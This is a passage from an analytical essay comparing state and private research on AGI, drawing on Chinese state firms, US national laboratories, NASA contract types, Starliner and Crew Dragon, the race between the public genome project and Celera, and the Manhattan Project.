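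State firms also tend to operate in protected industries. The economists ITIF describes suggest that private firms innovate more effectively because they face more competition. Wei and colleagues partly separated ownership from industry by following the same firms over time. They found that an increase in research spending produced a smaller percentage increase in patents at state firms. This is better evidence than the averages, because a firm's industry rarely changes. But stronger competition could still explain why patents respond more to spending at private firms, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

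The Chinese data best support the conclusion that state firms produce fewer patents per yuan of research. The size of the gap in useful knowledge is uncertain. Most of these firms did ordinary industrial research, and a well-funded AGI project with a single goal would differ from them in more than ownership.

### What happens when the owner changes

Studies that follow one company through privatisation avoid many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies, because its products, equipment and most of its staff stay the same at first. Jaffe and Lerner (1999) report in *Privatizing R&D*, an earlier version of their laboratory study, that many studies of privatised firms found a significant effect on performance. Manager turnover also often rises after a sale. Most of this evidence concerns profits and efficiency in general, so it is only indirect evidence about research.

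Fang, Lerner and Wu studied privatised Chinese firms and found, according to Wei and colleagues, that the firms' tendency to innovate was related to how well their region protected intellectual property. A private owner has little reason to pay for an invention that competitors can copy freely, so privatisation may do little for research where such protection is weak.

Governments also choose which firms to sell. In the survey that Wei and colleagues used, the state-owned share of firms fell from 30% in 1998 to 2% in 2009. Even if ownership had no effect, private firms would look better afterwards if officials sold the firms with the best prospects, and worse if they kept them.

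The American laboratories stayed in public ownership, but the Department of Energy sometimes replaced the contractor that ran one. AT&T gave up Sandia in 1992, after its own break-up and cuts to its basic research, so poor results at Sandia were probably not the reason. A laboratory's patents received roughly one extra citation each around the time of a contractor change. The increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Jaffe and Lerner compared each laboratory with its own record, and it rests on only 15 yearly observations. It is at most a hint that new management can improve a government laboratory without a change of owner.

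### Why ownership might matter

A company has what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint when it can expect more money after it fails. Suppose a project costs 10 million yuan to try. After a year it turns out badly, but another 6 million would produce something worth 8 million. The owner then gains 2 million by continuing, even though the project as a whole loses 8 million. Managers who know that the owner will always pay have little reason to avoid weak projects. They would propose fewer if the owner could credibly refuse.

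A state that cannot refuse further funding to weak projects can try to screen them out at the start. Boylston argues that state firms can in theory do research efficiently where the underlying science is well understood, but that soft budgets and political duties reduce this efficiency. By the same reasoning, screening would work poorly for AGI, because experts disagree about which approaches will succeed. Private labs with very rich parent companies or eager investors can also keep weak projects alive.

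A researcher could test for soft budgets by following projects that miss their early targets and seeing which owners keep funding them. The evidence from China is less direct. Wei and colleagues cite studies showing that the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis kept inefficient firms in business and lowered the return on state firms' capital. State firms could therefore get money despite poor results, but this evidence doesn't show what happened to their research projects.

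Long projects make the test harder, because a patient funder looks the same as one with a soft budget for the first few years. Some research takes a decade to produce a usable result, and a state may be more willing to wait than investors who want a return. If the state is usefully patient, enough of the projects it keeps alive should eventually succeed to pay for the rest, whereas few will succeed if its budget is merely soft. A three-year study is too short to distinguish the two. The long record of NIH support for drug targets suggests that public funders can be patient, but that evidence comes from grants to universities and does not show that state-owned companies are patient.

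Another possible cause is weak rewards. A manager at a private company may own shares in it, while the head of a government laboratory usually gains little from a successful invention. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tested stronger rewards in 1994, when its new contractor, Lockheed, gave up several million dollars of its yearly fee in exchange for a share of licence income. Researchers there founded 22 companies in 1995–97, compared with one in the previous three years, and yearly licence income rose from $7,000 in 1992 to $386,000 in 1998. *Public science and public innovation* (2011) also links higher patenting at national laboratories to both financial incentives and money set aside for working with industry.

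The Idaho contract also included training for researchers who wanted to start companies, and one of Lockheed's partners set up a $10 million fund to invest in them, so the rewards alone cannot explain the results. Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from its share by late 1997, a few percent of what it had given up. In 1998 the department decided to put the contract up for bids again, citing Lockheed's record on worker safety and its failure to complete an environmental clean-up at the agreed price. Rewarding one kind of output may have led managers to neglect others, which would be a serious problem at an AGI laboratory if rewards for speed led managers to neglect safety.

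Politicians can give a state organisation conflicting goals. Congress told the laboratories to help American industry, treat all companies fairly and avoid competing with private business, and its members disagreed about what this meant. After a dispute over radar patents between Livermore and a small Alabama company, a congressman from Alabama asked three committees to investigate how the laboratory was passing its technology to industry. To avoid such complaints, Livermore often encouraged companies to accept non-exclusive licences.

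Researchers can test for political influence on a laboratory when the government changes, because the laboratory's staff and equipment stay the same. Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and cut the money for joint agreements, which some of them considered "corporate welfare". The number of active agreements at the Department of Energy's laboratories fell from 1,677 in 1996 to 749 in 1997. So politicians could quickly change what the laboratories did, although this doesn't show that the remaining research got worse.

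ZEW, a German economic research institute, argues that state intervention in China held back technological progress and that research subsidies there replaced private spending without raising productivity in the long run. Wei and colleagues are less pessimistic, since their firm-level estimates suggest that subsidies can increase innovation. They object mainly to giving so much of the money to state firms. The disagreement matters for AGI because a government could subsidise private labs without taking control of them.

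### Checking a comparison

Suppose a minister reports that a state AI laboratory produces 40 patents per $100 million of research spending and a private laboratory produces 20. The following steps would help to decide whether the state laboratory is really more productive.

1. Find out who paid for the work, who owned the laboratory and who ran it. If a company runs the state laboratory, or the private lab lives on government contracts, the figures don't isolate ownership. NASA and SpaceX, for instance, differ in the terms of their contracts as well as in who owns them.
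2. Compare the same stage of work. If the private lab spends $60 million of each $100 million on turning research into products, and all its patents come from the other $40 million, it produces 50 patents per $100 million of comparable research and is ahead of the state laboratory.
3. Check what each patent is worth and whether both sides have the same reason to apply for one. The private lab may keep its best methods secret, while the state laboratory may have to meet a target for patents.
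4. Compare organisations of similar size in the same field and with similar competition. If possible, follow one organisation before and after a change of owner, and find out why the owner changed.
5. Ask what the next $100 million would produce. The average of 40 could include a few early successes that more money would not repeat.
6. Repeat the calculation with different starting years, and allow enough time for slow projects to finish.

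## Judging contracted research by the terms of the contract

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about a tenth of what NASA's cost model first predicted for a traditional programme. People often cite this as evidence that companies do research more cheaply than governments, but private contractors also did most of the work on NASA's earlier rockets. With SpaceX, NASA changed both the firm it hired and the way it paid, and either change could explain the saving.

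### Who pays for an overrun

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, often called "cost-plus", the state pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum, and the company bears any overrun. Suppose the air force wants a turbine blade that both sides expect to cost $100 million to develop. It can reimburse the company's costs and add a fixed fee of $8 million, or agree to a fixed price of $115 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

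| Actual cost | Reimbursed: state pays | Reimbursed: company earns | Fixed price: state pays | Fixed price: company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88 | 8 | 115 | 35 |
| 100 | 108 | 8 | 115 | 15 |
| 150 | 158 | 8 | 115 | −35 |

With reimbursement, the company earns $8 million whatever the blade costs, so it has little reason to save. It may gain from spending more, if the money pays for staff and equipment it can later use on other work. With a fixed price, it keeps every dollar it saves, including by skipping tests that the air force can't observe.

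A milestone contract splits the price into payments for agreed results. The air force might pay $23 million each time the blade passes one of five tests. If the company gives up after the second test, the state has lost $46 million rather than the full price. The company has to cover its costs between payments, which is hard for a small firm. The method also works only if officials refuse to pay for missed milestones.

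The type of contract often also determines who owns the result. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* (Zapata, 2017) explains that hardware built under a cost-plus contract becomes government property. When NASA buys a service at a fixed price, such as cargo delivery to the International Space Station, the company keeps the spacecraft and can sell flights to others.

Governments usually reimburse costs when the research is very uncertain. Suppose the blade is equally likely to cost $100 million or $300 million. If the state reimburses the cost and pays the same $8 million fee, it spends $208 million on average. A company that could not survive a loss would ask for a fixed price of at least $300 million, so reimbursement would save the state money unless the weaker incentive to control costs raised them by more than 46%. A large company with many projects could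 accept a lower price, because gains on some would offset losses on others. An optimistic company might bid $150 million and, if the blade turned out to be expensive, have to choose between a large loss and abandoning the job.

A fixed price also requires a stable specification. If the air force learns halfway through that it needs a different blade, it has to renegotiate with a company that no longer has any competitors for the work.

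The Space Review's *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the state pays a fixed price plus perhaps half of any costs above it. In the $150 million case from the table, the state would pay $132.5 million and the company would lose $17.5 million.

A simple comparison of contract types is misleading because officials tend to choose fixed prices for work they understand. Fixed-price projects could overrun less just because they are easier.

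### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

Around the end of 2010, NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 would have cost under different management. The model draws on data from more than 130 NASA and Air Force projects. Analysts enter facts about the hardware, such as the weight of its parts, and about how the work will be organised. The estimates were about $4.0 billion for a traditional NASA programme and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one.

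SpaceX put its spending at about $300 million, plus $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that contributed to the design. NASA's *Commercial Market Assessment for Crew and Cargo Systems* (2011) states that the agency verified these costs. The traditional estimate was therefore about ten times what SpaceX spent, and the commercial estimate was more than four times as much.

NASA staff then visited SpaceX and found that some of the inputs were wrong. More of the rocket came from Falcon 1 or from existing products than they had assumed, and they had counted some structural weight as electronics. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the corrected results. The table shows both sets in millions of 2010 dollars, with a third row calculated from the details of the second.

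| Estimate | Traditional | Commercial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one rocket | 3,977 | 1,695 | 2.3 |
| Revised, with two test rockets | 1,383 | 443 | 3.1 |
| Revised, same cost items on both sides | 900 | 443 | 2.0 |

The revision cut the traditional estimate by about two thirds, even though the new estimate also covered a second rocket. The claim of a tenfold saving therefore relies on an estimate that NASA replaced. The revised figure is about 3.5 times what SpaceX reported spending.

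The revised estimates also cover different things. The traditional estimate of $1,383 million includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises. The commercial estimate of $443 million, which assumes a fixed price, leaves these items out. They account for just over half of the gap between the two estimates. A real company would have to include some profit and some reserve in its price, so NASA would probably pay more than $443 million.

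The remaining factor of two comes from the analysts' assumptions about each kind of contract. For the fixed-price version they assumed no NASA oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, disciplined early studies and a fixed commitment of funds, and for the cost-plus version roughly the opposite. The model converted these assumptions into dollars, so its results are not evidence that a fixed price makes a team efficient.

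In the revised commercial estimate, development without the test rockets comes to $300 million, the same as SpaceX's own figure. The match is only weak evidence for the model, because NASA already knew what SpaceX had spent when it revised the inputs.

NASA verified the bill but says it did not analyse in detail why it was so low. SpaceX said it had a small workforce, few layers of management and little infrastructure, and did most of the work itself. It estimated that each dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost it $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. A company on a cost-plus contract could organise itself the same way, but it would have less reason to.

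Falcon 9 was also partly a public project. According to Zapata, NASA contributed $396 million to developing the rocket and its Dragon cargo capsule between 2006 and 2011, while SpaceX invested $454 million. SpaceX could justify its share partly because it expected to sell launches to other customers. Few vehicles have such a market. In *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* (2017), Zapata counts only two of the launchers and spacecraft that NASA had recently acquired commercially, Falcon 9 and the Atlas rocket, as having had non-government customers.

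A low cost to the company doesn't guarantee a low price for the state. The Space Review puts the list price of a Falcon 9 launch at two to four times SpaceX's estimated internal cost. It also reports that the price of a seat on SpaceX's crew capsule has risen faster than inflation while its main competitor has struggled.

### Comparing 203 space missions

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) contains the largest comparison of NASA and SpaceX. It covers 203 space missions, 181 by NASA between 1963 and 2019 and 22 by SpaceX between 2002 and 2021, and concludes that SpaceX was ten times cheaper and twice as fast.

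| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first successful launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |

The times imply that SpaceX was about 1.7 times as fast. They start at the decision to invest or the signing of a contract, so they leave out earlier planning.

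The evidence on cost is mostly about rockets and comes from several different comparisons. Ansar and Flyvbjerg find that a kilogram costs 44 times less to launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy than it did on the Space Shuttle, but only four times less than on Saturn V, the moon rocket of the 1960s. They put the saving in development costs at four to ten times, using NASA's first estimates for Falcon 9. With the revised estimate, the top of that range would be about 3.5 times.

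SpaceX's tiny cost overrun also follows largely from its contracts. SpaceX doesn't publish its internal costs by mission, so Ansar and Flyvbjerg compare its bid with what the customer finally paid. When the price is fixed, those two numbers stay close even if the company spends far more than it planned. For NASA, they compare the budget at the investment decision with the final cost, which shows the whole overrun. They acknowledge that this difference in method favours SpaceX, but argue that the company could not have stayed solvent while charging a tenth of its true costs. The argument is convincing against underpricing on that scale, but investors could have covered smaller losses.

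The two organisations were also often doing different jobs. NASA's Mars Observer carried eight scientific instruments to another planet, and NASA had to develop the spacecraft as well as get it launched. When SpaceX launches a customer's satellite, the years the customer spent building it don't count towards SpaceX's time. A fair test of speed would compare rockets with rockets and capsules with capsules. SpaceX might still prove faster, since Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that it built its first Merlin engine within three years, while earlier rocket engines had taken at least seven.

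They attribute SpaceX's better results to its strategy rather than to private ownership. SpaceX built a "platform", a standard design that it could repeat and improve, while NASA designed each mission from scratch. They point out that companies also fail with one-off projects and that a government could adopt a platform strategy. But the data can't separate the effect of strategy from the effects of ownership or contract terms, because the 203 missions come from only two organisations, which differ in their owners, contracts, strategies, eras and leaders all at once.

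SpaceX promised shorter schedules than NASA and finished sooner, but its promises were about as unreliable. All of its missions with schedule data were late, compared with nine in ten of NASA's. The difference in the size of the delays was not statistically significant, though with only 15 SpaceX missions, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Individual NASA projects also vary widely around the agency's average overrun. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's auditors, finds that the agency's major projects now in development have overrun by nearly $4.7 billion in total. Almost three quarters of that comes from one project, the Orion capsule for flights to the Moon. The other 17 projects account for about $1.2 billion.

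### Two capsules on the same terms

In 2014 NASA gave two companies fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract, for its Starliner capsule, was initially worth $4.2 billion, and SpaceX's, for Crew Dragon, $2.6 billion. The two contracts have since grown to a total of more than $8 billion. Both companies promised to be ready by 2017. Because the customer, the task and the type of contract were the same, comparing Boeing with SpaceX is a much better way to find out how much depends on the firm than comparing NASA with SpaceX.

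NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon to carry astronauts in 2020, three years late, and the spacecraft had flown 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026), a summary of an audit by NASA's inspector general.

Starliner is still not certified. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, some of its thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a Dragon in March 2025. The agency took 21 months to classify the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that in September NASA announced a plan to fly Starliner without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027 and with one in 2028, 11 years after the original date.

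The fixed price protected NASA from much of the cost, but not all of it. The Space Review puts Boeing's losses from exceeding its fixed prices at $2 billion, which the government would have paid under a cost-plus contract. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation Programs* recounts that in 2019 the inspector general found NASA had agreed to $187 million of unnecessary extra payments to Boeing, which NASA had hoped would reduce delays. In 2026 the inspector general questioned another $127.9 million, because NASA had authorised Boeing flights that might never take place. NASA has also paid $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights to replace Starliner's.

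These payments resemble the soft budgets that economists associate with state-owned firms. NASA wanted a second capsule to avoid depending on SpaceX, which made it hard to let Boeing fail. The auditors recommended that NASA delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified. Three months later, NASA announced that it would use its options for a fifth and sixth flight.

The contract may also have made the technical problems harder to catch. NASA had only limited rights to Boeing's data and did not use them to get the results of flight simulator training, so it never fully analysed the failures in that training. The inspector general also blames overconfidence. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules because it trusted Boeing's long experience in space and its use of parts that had flown before. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has since promised closer supervision of contractors and more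 engineers on the agency's own staff, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. More supervision should improve safety, but it will also bring back some of the costs that fixed-price contracts were supposed to remove.

GAO's totals don't include Starliner's delay, because the crew programme never set a cost or schedule baseline. A comparison of cost-plus and fixed-price overruns based on those totals would therefore omit the best-known fixed-price failure.

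Other fixed-price programmes have also kept to their prices better than to their schedules. New Space Economy reports that SpaceX's contract for a lunar lander has grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, but that SpaceX's lander won't be ready for a landing planned for June 2027. NASA also pays small companies fixed prices to deliver equipment to the Moon. It expected an average of 30 months from contract to launch, but by June 2024 the average was 44, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. Costs in that programme had also risen by $208 million, so the prices were not always fixed in practice.

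### Letting companies propose the topic

A contract also determines who decides what to develop. In its grant competitions for small businesses, the US Air Force used to specify the technology it wanted in great detail, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

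*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of competition. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many could win. Like Howell's earlier study of energy grants, the paper compares firms just above and just below the cut-off. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant.

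| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 points | about 17% |
| Venture capital investment | +12.0 points | about 7% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | about 11% |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. They did make a firm more likely to win further grants from the same programme. The Air Force wanted the grants to lead to technology it could use, so winning more grants instead was a sign of failure.

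Howell and colleagues found that differences between the applicants don't explain the result. Open competitions attracted younger firms, and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, and such firms might have gained more from any award. But open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific.

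Howell and colleagues think open awards worked because many firms already had a commercial technology that the military didn't know about. The grant gave a firm a reason to adapt it, and interest from a large customer helped persuade investors. If so, the money mostly helped the Air Force find and adapt existing work, and the method would be less useful for something with no civilian counterpart, such as a nuclear submarine. The awards were also small and paid only for an early study. Howell and colleagues measured whether firms won military contracts afterwards. Winning one is a reasonable sign that the Air Force valued a firm's work, but it doesn't show how well the technology performed.

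The result suggests that a government commissioning AGI should not specify the method too closely, because it would then need to know more than the labs about which method will work.

### Ownership, contract terms or the firm

The choice of firm best explains the difference between Crew Dragon and Starliner, since both companies were private and worked on similar terms. Cargo flights are a smaller example. Zapata calculates that, by mid-2017, deliveries to the space station under fixed-price contracts had cost NASA $89,000 per kilogram with SpaceX and $135,000 with its competitor Orbital ATK, in 2017 dollars. He estimates that the Space Shuttle would have cost $272,000 per kilogram at two flights a year and $96,000 at five. At five flights, the government's Shuttle would have been cheaper than Orbital ATK. Much of the Shuttle's cost was fixed, so the comparison depends on how much cargo NASA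 needed as well as on who carried it.

Contract terms clearly determine who pays for an overrun, and they probably affect the total cost too. Zapata estimated in 2017 that development would cost NASA $2.2 billion for Crew Dragon and $3.3 billion for Starliner, compared with $19.5 billion for Orion, a cost-plus project. So even Starliner, which failed, cost NASA about a sixth as much as Orion. Part of that gap exists because Orion has to travel to the Moon and the others only to low orbit. Orion also took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, while Starliner still can't carry a regular crew. NASA's revised estimates for Falcon 9 suggest that the contract and its management changed the cost by about a factor of two, but the analysts assumed most of that effect.

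None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ownership. Private companies built the hardware under both kinds of contract, and nobody has compared a government laboratory with a company on the same job with the same budget rules. Ownership does limit the choice of contract, because a government bears its own laboratory's losses and so can't shift the risk of an overrun to it. A state-run AGI effort in a government laboratory would therefore work much like a cost-plus project, whatever the terms of its agreement with the government.

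If the government hired private labs instead, it could offer a fixed price, but it would struggle to write the specification. NASA could describe a capsule that carries four people to a known orbit and brings them back. No one can describe AGI that precisely or say what it will cost, so the labs would probably insist on being reimbursed for their costs or demand a very high price. Paying for milestones might work better if officials could find tests that the labs could not pass just by training for them.

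The choice of lab could matter more than the terms. In 2014 Boeing was more experienced than SpaceX, and NASA had too much confidence in it. SpaceX built the capsule that worked, under a contract worth $2.6 billion at signing. If NASA had signed only with Boeing, it would still have no American capsule certified to carry crews to the space station, and would have had to keep buying seats from Russia, which had charged up to $90 million each.

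## Judging speed: crash programmes and races

Judged by output per dollar, much of NASA's spending on Starliner was wasted. But nobody knew in 2014 whether Boeing or SpaceX would succeed, and paying both gave NASA a better chance of having a capsule by about 2020. Sponsors in a hurry often spend more to finish sooner, so whoever gets more from each dollar won't necessarily finish first.

### What it costs to finish sooner

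A sponsor can speed up a project by adding people, although each extra person usually helps less than the last. It can also start one stage before the previous one has produced all its results, at the risk of having to redo work. Or it can try several approaches at once, knowing that some will prove unnecessary.

Scherer (1966) analysed the last of these in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. One example has ten approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Suppose the approaches are ten alloys for a turbine blade, each taking a year and $100 million to try. The sponsor stops at the end of the first year in which an alloy works, or when it has tried all ten.

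| Alloys tried per year | Longest possible time | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4.5 years | $446 million |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | $496 million |
| 5 | 2 years | 1.3 years | $664 million |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year | $1,000 million |

The chance of success is 89% in every row. Moving from one alloy a year to two saves about two years for $50 million. Moving from five to ten saves only four months and costs another $336 million. Scherer shows that, under a wide range of assumptions, each further cut in time costs more than the last. The more valuable the result, the more approaches a sponsor should try at once.

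A less efficient sponsor can win a race by making more attempts each year. Suppose a private lab tries two alloys a year at $100 million each, while a state laboratory pays $200 million per alloy but can afford five a year. If each has its own list of ten alloys, the state laboratory succeeds in an earlier year 52% of the time, they succeed in the same year 29% of the time, and the private lab is ahead 18% of the time. The state laboratory spends $1.3 billion on average and the private lab $496 million.

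That result depends on the state laboratory's five approaches being as promising as the lab's two. Scherer warns that when one organisation runs many approaches, those approaches tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, citing the Air Force's early work on protecting warheads from the heat of re-entry. If this tendency halved the chance of success for each of the state laboratory's alloys to 10%, it would have a 41% chance of success each year, compared with 36% for the lab, which has a fifth of the budget.

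Parallel work also gives up some learning. A team that tries ten alloys at once can't use each failure to choose the next alloy. If AI developers learn how to build each model mainly from the one before, a state project can't save much time by building ten generations at once, though it could still test many ideas within each generation.

All this is theory, and Scherer notes that the trade-off is very hard to measure because nobody can run the same research project twice under controlled conditions. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) came closest, with data on 29 new products. It compared how long the projects took with the durations that would have earned the most profit. The results depend on managers' estimates, and a manager may not know what a faster version of the project would have cost.

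### The race for the human genome

The best-documented race between publicly funded research and a company was the one to sequence the human genome, or read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in order. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. The NIH and the Department of Energy paid for the American part, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for much of the British part. Universities and non-profit institutes did most of the work, so the race is better evidence about grant-funded science than about state laboratories.

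In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. Its planned budget was $300 million, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?* Celera's partner, Perkin-Elmer, was about to launch a faster sequencing machine. John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) that the project's leaders met days later in "shock, anger and despair".

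The two sides used different methods. Sequencing machines can read only short pieces of DNA, so a computer has to work out how the pieces fit together. The public project first divided the genome into large overlapping sections whose positions it knew, then broke up and reassembled each section separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once. That avoided the mapping work but made reassembly harder, because long stretches of human DNA repeat and a computer can easily put a piece in the wrong place.

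The dates below come mainly from Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010) and two BioCentury news reports, *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999) and *Celera crosses finish line* (2000).

| Date | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Moves its finish from 2005 to 2003 | Preparing |
| March 1999 | Leading centres have over $80 million to speed up | Says it doesn't matter who finishes first |
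| Mid-1999 | Starts large-scale sequencing | Preparing |
| September 1999 | Sequencing | Starts on human DNA |
| April 2000 | Sequencing | Finishes reading one person's DNA |
| June 2000 | Joint announcement | Joint announcement |
| February 2001 | Publishes its draft | Publishes its draft and stops |
| April 2003 | Declares the sequence complete | No longer sequencing |

Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* says the joint announcement followed an uneasy truce, so the tie was partly a diplomatic arrangement. The public project began nine years before Celera started on human DNA, but it spent much of its early years on maps, methods and simpler organisms. Both sides did most of their sequencing for the draft in the same year or so.

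yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* reports that people still disagree about whether Celera sped up the public project. The project was already ahead of schedule in 1993, when unexpected progress forced its leaders to revise the first five-year plan. American funding didn't jump after Celera appeared. It grew by 14% in fiscal 1998, which began before Celera existed, then by 4%, 14% and 9% in the next three years. The clearest change was in the order of the work. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes how the project responded to Celera by asking for more money and putting a rough draft first. Celera probably brought the draft forward, but its effect on the date of the finished sequence is less certain.

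### How much of the result was Celera's own

From 1996, under rules agreed in Bermuda, the public project aimed to put new sequence online within a day. Some centres were much slower, and *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the rules, reports that a few released data only quarterly in 1997. Celera could use everything the public project posted while restricting the use of its own data, so it had the benefit of both teams' work, as a closed team does in a race against an open one.

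Celera used the public data heavily. It had read each letter of the genome about five times on average, in random pieces, and added the public sequence, cut into 550-letter pieces that each overlapped the next by half. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, argue that such regular pieces preserve nearly all of the public project's assembly. They tested this on chromosome 22, whose sequence was already finished. When they cut it into the same regular pieces, a computer reassembled half of it in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random pieces that covered each letter five times, the figure was 11,000.

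All three were leaders of the public project and had a reason to play down Celera's achievement. But Celera's 2001 paper included no assembly made from its own data alone, so it could not show what the company would have achieved without the public project. Celera's method did work. The company assembled the mouse genome from its own data in 2001, and *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004) describes a new human assembly that used only Celera's data and sequences from the ends of large DNA sections.

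Which project won therefore depends on whether the race was to a draft or a finished sequence. Celera produced a draft in less than three years, with a lot of help from public data. Only the public project produced a finished sequence. NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, defines a draft as covering about 90% of the genome at 99.9% accuracy, and a finished sequence as covering more than 95% at 99.99% accuracy, a tenth of the error rate.

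### Why $3 billion against $300 million is a bad comparison

The figures often used to compare the public Human Genome Project with Celera, $3 billion and $300 million, cover different work. Celera's $300 million was a planned cost, and it paid for a draft. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page explains that the $3 billion was a projection for 13 years of work on human diseases, yeast, worms, mice, new technology and ethics, with human sequencing only a small part. Actual American funding for 1990–2003 totalled $3.7 billion.

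Costs were also falling so fast that a later start was a large advantage. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the first genome took six to eight years and roughly $1 billion to sequence. On the day it was finished in 2003, scientists could have sequenced a second one in three to four months for $30–50 million. That is a 20- to 33-fold fall in cost with no change in who did the work. Adjusting the comparison for Celera's use of public data would require putting a price on data that the public project gave away.

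### What Celera's ownership did to later research

Celera charged drug companies $5–15 million a year for access to its data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These terms applied to 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera had sequenced before the public project. Each gene became free to use when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

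Williams compared Celera's genes with others that scientists first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on links between each Celera gene and diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Companies and hospitals used 3.0% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left for Celera may have been less promising.

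To deal with this, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose as soon as a gene became free. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes freed in 2002 with the 635 freed in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it was in, so the comparison is close to a fair test. The two groups soon had similar rates of new publications, but knowledge about the genes freed in 2003 stayed behind, by an amount consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's ownership reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

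Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If its entry meant the whole genome was sequenced sooner, research on every gene could start sooner. As a rough calculation, if 1,047 genes lost a year of research and 635 lost two, the total loss is 2,317 gene-years, or about one month per gene when spread over all 27,882 genes. So if the race sped up sequencing by more than about a month, the gain was probably larger than the loss, assuming that all genes matter equally.

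The best outcome would have been the race without the restrictions. Williams suggests that a government could have bought out Celera's rights and made the data free. A government could also buy out a private lab's rights to its AI methods, although it might not want to publish them.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who think a state could build AGI quickly usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that a congressional commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

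The US Army took over the bomb work in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, which would now be about $120 billion a year. The project paid for speed by pursuing several approaches at once. It built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, built reactors to make plutonium, and worked on two bomb designs. When the simpler design was found in 1944 not to work with plutonium, a team was already developing the other one.

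By 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than three years and had calculated that a bomb was probably possible. The goal was fixed and easy to test. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project shows how fast a state can move without competing companies, but not that it can overtake companies that are already ahead. The government also hired companies such as DuPont to build and run the project's plants, and the University of California to run Los Alamos.

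Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is a useful warning against giving one person enormous responsibility, but is leading AI policy in the wrong direction. Nuclear technology has nothing like the public release of an AI model, which millions of people can then use for good or harm. Release also affects speed, because a lab can use the revenue from one model to pay for the next, whereas a bomb project is finished when the bomb works. A secret state AI project would have no such revenue, so its managers would have to ask for more money every year.

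The historian Adam Tooze writes in a 2026 column for the Chinese outlet Caixin that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, came out of the private sector, from the business of search engines and advertising.

Apollo, which reached the moon in eight years, had no private rival either. Its spending also peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, and NASA's total spending peaked at about 0.7%. Engineers had to invent a great deal, but they understood the physics, and everyone could tell whether astronauts had landed and come back.

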